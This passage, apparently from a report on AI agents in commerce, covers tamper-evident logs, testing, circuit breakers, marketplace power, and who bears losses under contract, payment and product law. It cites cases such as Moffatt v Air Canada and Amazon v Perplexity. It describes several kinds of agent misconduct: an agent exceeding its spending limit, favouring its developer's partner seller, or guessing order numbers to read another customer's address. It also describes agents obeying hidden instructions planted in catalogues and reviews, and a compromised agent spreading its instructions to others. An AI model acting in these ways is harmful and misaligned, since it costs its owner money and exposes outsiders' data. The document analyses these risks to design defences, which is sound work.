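The companies can make changes detectable by linking the entries. Each new entry contains the order number and a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If the supplier deletes "substitute the cheaper model", the later hashes no longer match. The supplier could recalculate them all, so the two companies also exchange signed copies of their latest hash every evening. After that, each company can prove it if the other alters that day's entries. The hashes don't reveal the entries, so the supplier can keep its lowest price secret unless an arbitrator needs to see it.

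A company can still record something false or leave an entry out. Its signature proves only that it vouched for the record. Records from third parties make lying riskier, because a carrier might have logged 38 chairs leaving the warehouse when the supplier logged 40.

Mallah argues that logs should record an agent's plans and its messages to other agents as well as its final actions. He says that few consumer products have tamper-evident logs that users can read, although nothing technical prevents companies from adding them.

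### Testing together and reporting failures

Companies could have their agents bargain with one another in a shared test environment before trading for real. A firm could then test its agent against a supplier's agent without seeing the supplier's instructions. Reid and colleagues also recommend adding a deliberately compromised agent to see whether its instructions spread to the others, which companies can't learn by testing each agent alone.

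Testing every pair of agents can become expensive. A marketplace with 200 buyers and 50 suppliers has 10,000 possible pairs. At 300 runs for each pair and 10 cents a run, testing them all would cost $300,000. If the buyers use only ten different agent products and the suppliers only eight, the marketplace could test the 80 product combinations for $2,400, but it would miss faults that come from the instructions a company gives its own agent.

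A supplier could also submit a well-behaved agent for testing and then trade with a different one. Or it could use the tests to study how the firm's agent bargains, so the organiser should limit who can read the transcripts. Even if the supplier is honest, a pass becomes outdated when either company changes its agent.

Companies learn about other failures only during real trade, and sharing reports of them can protect later buyers. Suppose a fraudulent supplier takes $2,000 from one firm after another, and the marketplace suspends it after three reports. If one victim in ten reports the fraud promptly, the supplier will cheat about 30 firms and take $60,000 on average. If only one in 100 does, the supplier will cheat about 300 firms and take $600,000.

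Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear bad publicity. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents record harms only after they become known, so the databases miss most failures that companies find internally. Mallah wants mandatory reporting above a certain scale and a national team for agent incidents, similar to the teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. He bases his proposal on companies' incentives and doesn't estimate how many incidents go unreported.

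Companies can share warnings without sharing all their data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by exchanging patterns instead of customer data. Similarly, a chair buyer could report hidden text it found in a catalogue without disclosing its order.

### Slowing or stopping a market

Reports of fraud come too late when agents place 1,000 orders in an afternoon and their owners discover the problem on delivery day. A marketplace could limit the loss with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses activity once that activity passes a threshold. If the rule pauses payments to any new supplier after 50 orders of $5,920, the buyers' combined loss is at most $296,000 instead of $5.92 million. But a cheat with 20 accounts could still take the full $5.92 million unless the marketplace can tell that the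 accounts have the same owner.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them. This makes evasion harder, but an honest supplier with a popular sale won't know how to avoid a pause. Competitors could also place fake orders to trigger one.

Delays can help even when nobody is cheating. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurer that cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all switch to another insurer. If every switch took a few days to complete, insurers would have time to adjust before the next wave. A spending limit can't prevent these swings, because each agent acts within its own authority.

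In the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. This would slow the spread of losses, but the two economies can never be fully separate, because a supplier that trades through agents still has to pay its staff in dollars. The researchers acknowledge this and add that no single actor controls how separate the economies are. If one marketplace imposes delays, impatient traders can go to another.

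Nobody can yet halt agents across platforms, so a supplier that one marketplace has paused can keep selling on another. Stock exchanges can stop trading, software registries can withdraw a faulty version, and cybersecurity teams coordinate across companies. But Reid and colleagues found no forum in which operators of agent platforms could combine these methods, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted honest trade. Card networks may come closest, since they can refuse a merchant's payments on many websites at once, but they can't stop an agent from reserving stock, sending messages or paying in some other way.

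### What runs and what is still a proposal

Mao and colleagues describe the blockchain schemes below as of early 2026, and Reid and colleagues describe the other efforts as of August.

| Shared control | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Telling merchants and banks that an agent made a card purchase | Mastercard Agent Pay in Australia | In use since January 2026 |
| Escrow for services that charge by use | Machine Payments Protocol on the Tempo blockchain | In use |
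| Escrow with an evaluator agent | Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol | In use on Virtuals' own platform |
| A common standard for evaluator escrow | ERC-8183 | Draft |
| Escrow and dispute handling across blockchains | OKX's Agent Payments Protocol | Announced, with these features still to come |
| Sharing fraud patterns | Swift and 13 banks | Trial in 2025 |
| Shared reputation records | MIT's Project NANDA | In development |
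| Joint testing of different owners' agents | Several research projects | In development |
| Widely trusted agent identities | None | Standards exist, but no issuer |
| Halting agents across platforms | None | Proposal |

The controls already in use mostly concern payment. None of them would have revealed to the chair firm, before it paid, that the armrests were fixed.

### Should the marketplace operator be in charge?

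A marketplace operator is well placed to run most of these controls because every order passes through its systems. It can hold the payment, keep both sides' records and remove a catalogue with hidden instructions before another buyer's agent reads it. It may also notice that five supposedly independent suppliers share a bank account, which no single buyer could see. As a condition of membership, it can require controls that members wouldn't choose for themselves. For example, suppliers that profit from matching each other's prices have no reason to monitor for collusion.

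The same position gives the operator a lot of power. A supplier that makes most of its sales on one marketplace may not survive expulsion, even if the expulsion was a mistake. The operator may also hold thousands of companies' budgets, quotes and lowest prices, and a single breach could expose them all. Mao and colleagues note that rankings, reputations and escrow decisions can be turned into money, which gives dishonest insiders a motive to manipulate them.

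An operator may also favour its own agents. Suppose it charges other suppliers a 10% commission, which earns it $592 on the firm's order. If it could supply similar chairs itself at a cost of $5,200, it would earn $720 at the same price. It therefore has $128 to gain from placing its own chairs higher in the results, and it can read its competitors' quotes before setting its price. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants because their study doesn't cover market failures. But an operator, unlike an ordinary participant, can read everyone else's messages and decide who appears first.

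Competition limits such abuse if suppliers can easily leave. But a supplier with 3,000 good reviews on one marketplace may have to start with none on another. Portable reputation records would make leaving easier, though they would also let dishonest suppliers take their fake reviews with them.

Splitting up the operator's jobs would give stronger protection. A separate company could hold the escrow money, an outside auditor could check the rankings, and an independent arbitrator could hear appeals from expelled suppliers. Fraud becomes harder to spot when no one sees all the data, but the companies could share warning patterns, as the banks did in Swift's trial.

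The chair firm is probably safer ordering from an unknown supplier on a marketplace with escrow than on the open internet. It should still keep its own spending cap and copy of the messages. If the marketplace operator also sells chairs, the firm should get at least one quote from outside the marketplace.

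## Who bears the loss when an agent causes harm?

Escrow, bonds and spending caps reduce the loss from a bad purchase, but somebody has to bear the rest. The agent can't, because it owns nothing and isn't a legal person. Existing law usually determines whether the loss falls on the chair firm, the supplier, a payment company, the developer that sold the agent or an outsider. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that manages a global system of company identifiers, argues in a paper on agent payments that established legal principles can already allocate liability. It says new law is needed less than practical ways to prove who authorised what.

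### The agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the firm's agent agrees to pay $6,200 for the chairs despite a $6,000 limit. The supplier can normally insist on the full price. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every US state except New York has adopted, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The drafters' commentary treats such a program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

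A human buyer who overspent would owe the firm the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who is allowed to spend $100 on a courier, spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50. A software agent can't repay anyone, so the firm loses the $200 unless it can recover the money from the supplier or the developer.

If a buyer's agent exceeds a limit the buyer set, the buyer has a strong argument against the supplier only if the supplier knew about the limit, because a seller can't rely on authority that it knows a buyer's representative lacks. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar rule for software in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law generally attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, but the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have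 expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

The firm hides its limit to get a better price, which makes this defence harder to use. The firm can partly avoid this problem by telling suppliers beforehand that no order binds it until its payment software has approved the total.

To enforce the order, the supplier has to show that it came from the firm's agent, normally with its order record or the agent's signature. The firm needs its dated instruction and any message that told the supplier about the limit. A claim against the developer requires proof that the agent departed from a clear instruction, and the developer may hold the only detailed log. Many software contracts also cap the developer's liability at a year's fees. At $30 a month, that is $360, which would cover the $200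 but very little of a $20,000 mistake.

Vague instructions are harder to judge. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. In agency law, an assistant's authority includes whatever the assistant reasonably understands the task to require. An owner who asks for eggs presumably wants a good price, but in a shortage even a careful human might pay more than usual.

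An agent can also stay within its spending limit but serve someone other than its owner. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent buys an item for $450 instead of $425 because its developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. The owner of a software agent would have to show that the developer owed a similar duty, and would need the developer's records even to discover the cheaper offer.

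Payment law offers limited protection. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act can limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised debit payments to $50 if she reports the problem quickly. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that this protection may not apply when she gives her card or credentials to an agent that then buys something she didn't intend. Whether courts treat the agent as another person she gave her card to or as a tool she used to pay, the payment may count as authorised. The Act covers only personal accounts, so it wouldn't protect the chair firm.

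EU law requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, and a record that her card was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. Banks can agree different terms with business customers. If an agent's owner had signed a spending limit of $6,000, the limit would help show that she didn't consent to a $6,200 payment, but not that a $5,900 order was for the wrong chairs. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, asks how to uphold the fixed requirements of payment law when an AI system's behaviour can vary.

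A payment company can choose to absorb the loss. American Express says it will cover errors involving agents that use its new developer kit, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. How much this protects an agent's owner depends on what the company counts as an error, since the owner might call any purchase she regrets an error.

### The counterparty deceives the agent

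If the supplier promised adjustable armrests and delivered fixed ones, it has broken the contract, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The firm needs to prove only what the supplier promised and what it delivered. A signed checkout that mentions the armrests would prove the promise. If the promise appeared only in the chat, the supplier may argue that the written order replaced it, and the firm may have to claim misrepresentation instead.

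*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

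Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. A screenshot recorded the chatbot's words. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits a supplier whose sales agent misdescribes a chair.

A supplier might object that no person at the chair firm read the message, so nobody relied on it. That objection is hard to reconcile with the view that the agent is the firm's tool, though courts have had few chances to test it. To prove fraud, the firm would also have to show that the supplier knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true. That evidence would be in the supplier's instructions to its agent and its stock records, which the firm could probably obtain only through a court. The firm should also keep its own copy of the conversation, because a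 supplier that uses a hosted sales agent may not have a transcript.

A chargeback is usually quicker. Under the card networks' rules, the buyer's bank can reverse a charge for goods that never arrive or don't match their description, typically within about 120 days. The merchant can contest the claim with its own records. Bank transfers generally have no equivalent. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses up to £85,000 for many payments that fraudsters trick them into making, but this doesn't cover honest disputes over quality.

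Hidden instructions can make it unclear whether a consumer authorised a payment. Suppose an attacker's hidden instruction makes a consumer's agent reveal her card number, and the attacker spends $500 with it. She has a good claim that the payment was unauthorised. If the instruction instead makes the agent buy $500 of worthless goods from the attacker, the bank can argue that she authorised the purchase by giving the agent her card for shopping. Both cases involve the same kind of attack and the same loss, and her agent's log may be the only record that distinguishes them.

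If an outsider planted the line in a customer review on the supplier's website, the supplier may not have lied. The firm would then have to show that the supplier took too little care over its site.

Merchants have the opposite worry. If the firm's agent misreads an accurate listing and orders fixed armrests, the firm may still ask its bank to reverse the charge. The supplier then has to defend a sale in which it did nothing wrong.

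### The agents record different terms

Suppose the firm's agent records a price of $5,680 with free delivery, while the supplier's agent records $5,920. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in each side's position would have understood from the messages, and give much less weight to what either agent privately recorded. If the supplier wrote "we'll take care of delivery", the firm has a fair argument that delivery was free.

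If both readings are equally reasonable, the outcome depends on how important the disputed term is. A court might set a reasonable delivery charge and keep the rest of the deal. If the two sides meant different chairs, it might find that they never had a contract. The firm would then return the chairs and the supplier would refund the price, but they could still argue over who pays for the wasted freight.

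Both companies should hold the same messages, so evidence is less of a problem here than in a fraud case. Section 10 of UETA also gives them a reason to confirm terms before ordering. If they agree on a procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure.

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, shows how hard it is to apply the law of mistake to software. A cryptocurrency exchange's pricing program failed, and a trading firm's program sold ether there at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the firm must have known the price was a mistake, but nobody at the firm had seen the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer had known and expected when he wrote the software. They found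 no knowledge of a mistake and held that the exchange had broken its contract. One judge disagreed and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's test suits a program that always does the same thing with the same input. A language model's programmer can't predict each bargain, and it isn't obvious whether the programmer is the developer that trained the model or the office manager who told it to buy chairs. The dissenting judge's test is easier to apply to agents, because a court can ask whether listing a $14 chair beside $140 ones was an obvious error without working out what anyone was thinking.

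### A third party suffers the loss

Suppose the firm's agent guesses order numbers on the carrier's tracking page and reads another customer's address. That customer has no contract with the firm, so she would usually have to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused her loss. The carrier may also be liable if its page revealed addresses to anyone who guessed a number. In the EU, she could seek compensation, including for distress, under data protection law.

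The carrier's log would show the requests, and the firm's log might show why the agent made them. The customer has neither log and may not know that anything happened, much as the Australian government didn't know about the access to its Medicare portal until OpenAI disclosed it.

Purely financial losses are harder to recover than losses from injury or property damage. If an agent's false reservations leave another buyer without chairs, that buyer has only lost money. Courts in the US and England often reject negligence claims of this kind, partly because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people.

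The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim against a developer. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

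Most losses from shopping agents fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the chair firm, and they can claim only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used only for work don't count. The directive could help a family whose defective agent wiped the photographs from a home computer, but it wouldn't cover a $200 overspend, the wrong armrests or a disputed delivery charge. Claimants have to rely mainly on national law for such losses, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

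### May a website exclude a customer's agent?

A website's owner can be an unwilling party to a purchase. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which logs into customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself and broke the site's terms. On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued, because it found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking.

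The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that the ruling depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

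The Ninth Circuit judges called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They limited the ruling to anti-hacking law and said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms with users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, since Amazon might pursue them instead.

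The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing in its case against Perplexity AI. It argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it, as MLex reported in *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

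Amazon then relied more on contract. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Amazon told Muse's users in a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. It also alleged that Muse captured customers' credentials, although Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see passwords or payment methods.

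The judge has since dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* on 1 December. None of these rulings is a final judgment, and none gives agents a general right to enter a website. If a supplier's terms forbid agents, the chair firm risks losing its account or facing a contract claim, even if its developer has a defence under anti-hacking law.

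### Six banks propose a rule

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The paper proposes, as part of its safety principle, that losses should fall where risks and errors enter a transaction, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). Its five principles are voluntary and have no timetable.

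In PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks complain of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of disputes that leave out some of the companies involved. An ordinary card dispute involves the customer's bank and the merchant, but the agent's developer may have caused the mistake. The banks therefore want every relevant company to take part in the dispute, and they want records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent that investigators can check. The aim is a record that runs from the instruction to the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

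Some of the banks' concerns resemble Riedl and Desai's loyalty problem. InfoCom notes that higher commissions could lead an agent to favour a product or payment method. According to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, the banks also warn of agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections, and they plan to talk to policymakers about mandatory disclosure of an agent's involvement.

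Banks have an interest in this rule because they refund many unauthorised payments and would like developers to share the cost. The rule is still a sensible starting point for disputes where the records show one clear mistake. It is less helpful when several failures combine, for example when a supplier's website carries hidden text, the agent obeys it and the bank misses an unusual payment. The banks also define agentic commerce as payments between consumers and merchants, so their proposal does not cover a purchase by the chair firm. The Paypers reported in *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* that the banks plan a second paper on putting the principles into practice.

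The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, says liability is unresolved. It says the Mills Review, run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, will need to address the main barrier to adoption.

### Who should pay?

Lawmakers could make the owner pay for any harm its agent causes, as employers generally pay for their employees' mistakes at work. They could make the developer pay, as manufacturers pay for defective products. Or they could make whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay, an approach that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents.

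| Case | The owner pays | The developer pays | Whoever could prevent it most cheaply pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent spends $200 too much | The firm has a reason to set a firm cap | The developer has a reason to fix the fault for every customer, but owners may write careless instructions | The developer if the agent ignored a clear limit, otherwise the firm |
| The supplier lies about the armrests | The firm pays for the supplier's fraud | The developer pays for a lie it may have no way to detect | The supplier, which only had to tell the truth |
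| The agents record totals $240 apart | There are two owners, so the rule doesn't identify one | There may be two developers, with the same result | Whoever runs the ordering system and could compare the totals |
| The agent reads another customer's address | The customer can claim from the firm if she can trace it | The customer may find the developer more easily than the firm | The carrier if its page had no protection, otherwise the firm or the developer |

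An owner may object that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent would meet. The chair firm can't read the supplier's instructions, and even 300 clean tests leave a good deal of uncertainty about real suppliers. This could be a complete defence in a negligence case, because a firm that took reasonable care would owe nothing. The outsider would then bear the loss.

The usual argument for making the firm pay is that it chose to deploy the agent. It knew that strangers would write much of what the agent read, even if it couldn't predict exactly how they might trick it, and it could have limited the agent's tools or stayed on a supervised marketplace. The firm also keeps what it saves by using the agent, so unless it has to pay for outsiders' losses, it may keep using an agent that does more harm than good.

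This reply is convincing when the victim is an outsider who never agreed to deal with agents. It is much weaker when the victim is the supplier, because the supplier also chose to trade through an agent. It also doesn't settle a dispute between the agent's owner and its developer, since the developer chose to sell the agent and knows more about its faults. A reasonable compromise is to let the outsider claim from the owner, who can then recover the money from a dishonest supplier or a negligent developer. That way, the outsider doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

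If developers had to pay for every loss, they would in effect be selling insurance with each agent. If each agent sold wastes an average of $60, the developer has to add about $60 to its price. Careful owners would subsidise careless ones unless the developer charged more for higher spending limits. But the developer is the right defendant when one fault harms many customers and none of them could have found it.

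Calabresi's approach gives the best answers in the table, but it requires information that courts may not have. Suppose one order in 200 produces a $240 mismatch, for an average loss of $1.20 an order. To prevent this, the firm could have an employee check each order for $2, the supplier could check each one for 80 cents, or the marketplace could compare the totals automatically for 10 cents. The marketplace should bear the loss, since it would then add the check. But a court would spend far more than $240 working this out, so a marketplace or a legislature would have to set a fixed rule for each common type of failure.

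As the banks emphasise, it is sometimes cheaper to prevent an error somewhere other than where it enters. For example, hidden text may enter through one careless supplier's page, but a developer might protect thousands of buyers from it with a single update.

### Insurance

The chair firm could buy insurance against a loss it can't afford, but standard business policies may not cover it. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, while cyber and crime policies often require a break-in or a particular kind of fraud. An insurer could argue that a bad order placed by an authorised agent is neither a break-in nor that kind of fraud. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

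A specialist insurer would struggle to set a premium. After 300 tests without a failure, the firm's average loss could be from nothing to about $660 a purchase, depending on how closely real counterparties resemble the simulated ones. An insurer that covers thousands of firms can learn from their claims, but one fault in a widely used agent could cause many claims at once. The insurer would probably limit its total payout for any one fault and require spending caps.

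### Owners who can't pay or can't be found

Liability deters an owner only up to the amount the owner can lose. A $300 safeguard that eliminates a 1% annual chance of a $95,000 loss to outsiders would save an owner who can pay every claim an average of $950 a year in liability. A company with only $10,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so it would save an average of $100 a year and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for car accidents, if insurers charged less to owners who had the safeguard.

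An unidentified owner pays nothing unless the victim can trace it. A court may order a marketplace, bank or hosting company to reveal a customer's name, but the application could cost more than the chairs. When a human agent conceals who they are working for, the other side can usually hold the agent to the contract, but this doesn't work with software. A marketplace that admits agents without checking their owners could therefore guarantee the owners' debts up to a fixed amount. A guarantee of $500 an order would give the marketplace a reason to verify owners before allowing larger orders.

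### Claims across borders

If the chair firm is in the US and the supplier is in Germany, the UN convention on international sales of goods governs the contract unless they have excluded it. The supplier must deliver chairs that match the contract, and the firm must report any defect within a reasonable time. The law is fairly clear, but if the supplier's money is in Germany, a US judgment is of little use until a German court recognises it. Getting that recognition could easily cost more than $5,920. A card dispute is usually much cheaper, since the network's rules bind banks in both countries.

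Someone outside the transaction has no card payment to reverse. If an Australian company's agent, running on a US server, exposes a French customer's address, she may be able to sue in France. But if the company has no money in Europe, she would probably need an Australian court's help to collect any damages she wins. She would also need the agent's log, which could be on the US server and kept only briefly. She should ask for the log to be preserved as soon as she learns of the breach, even before she knows which court will hear her claim.
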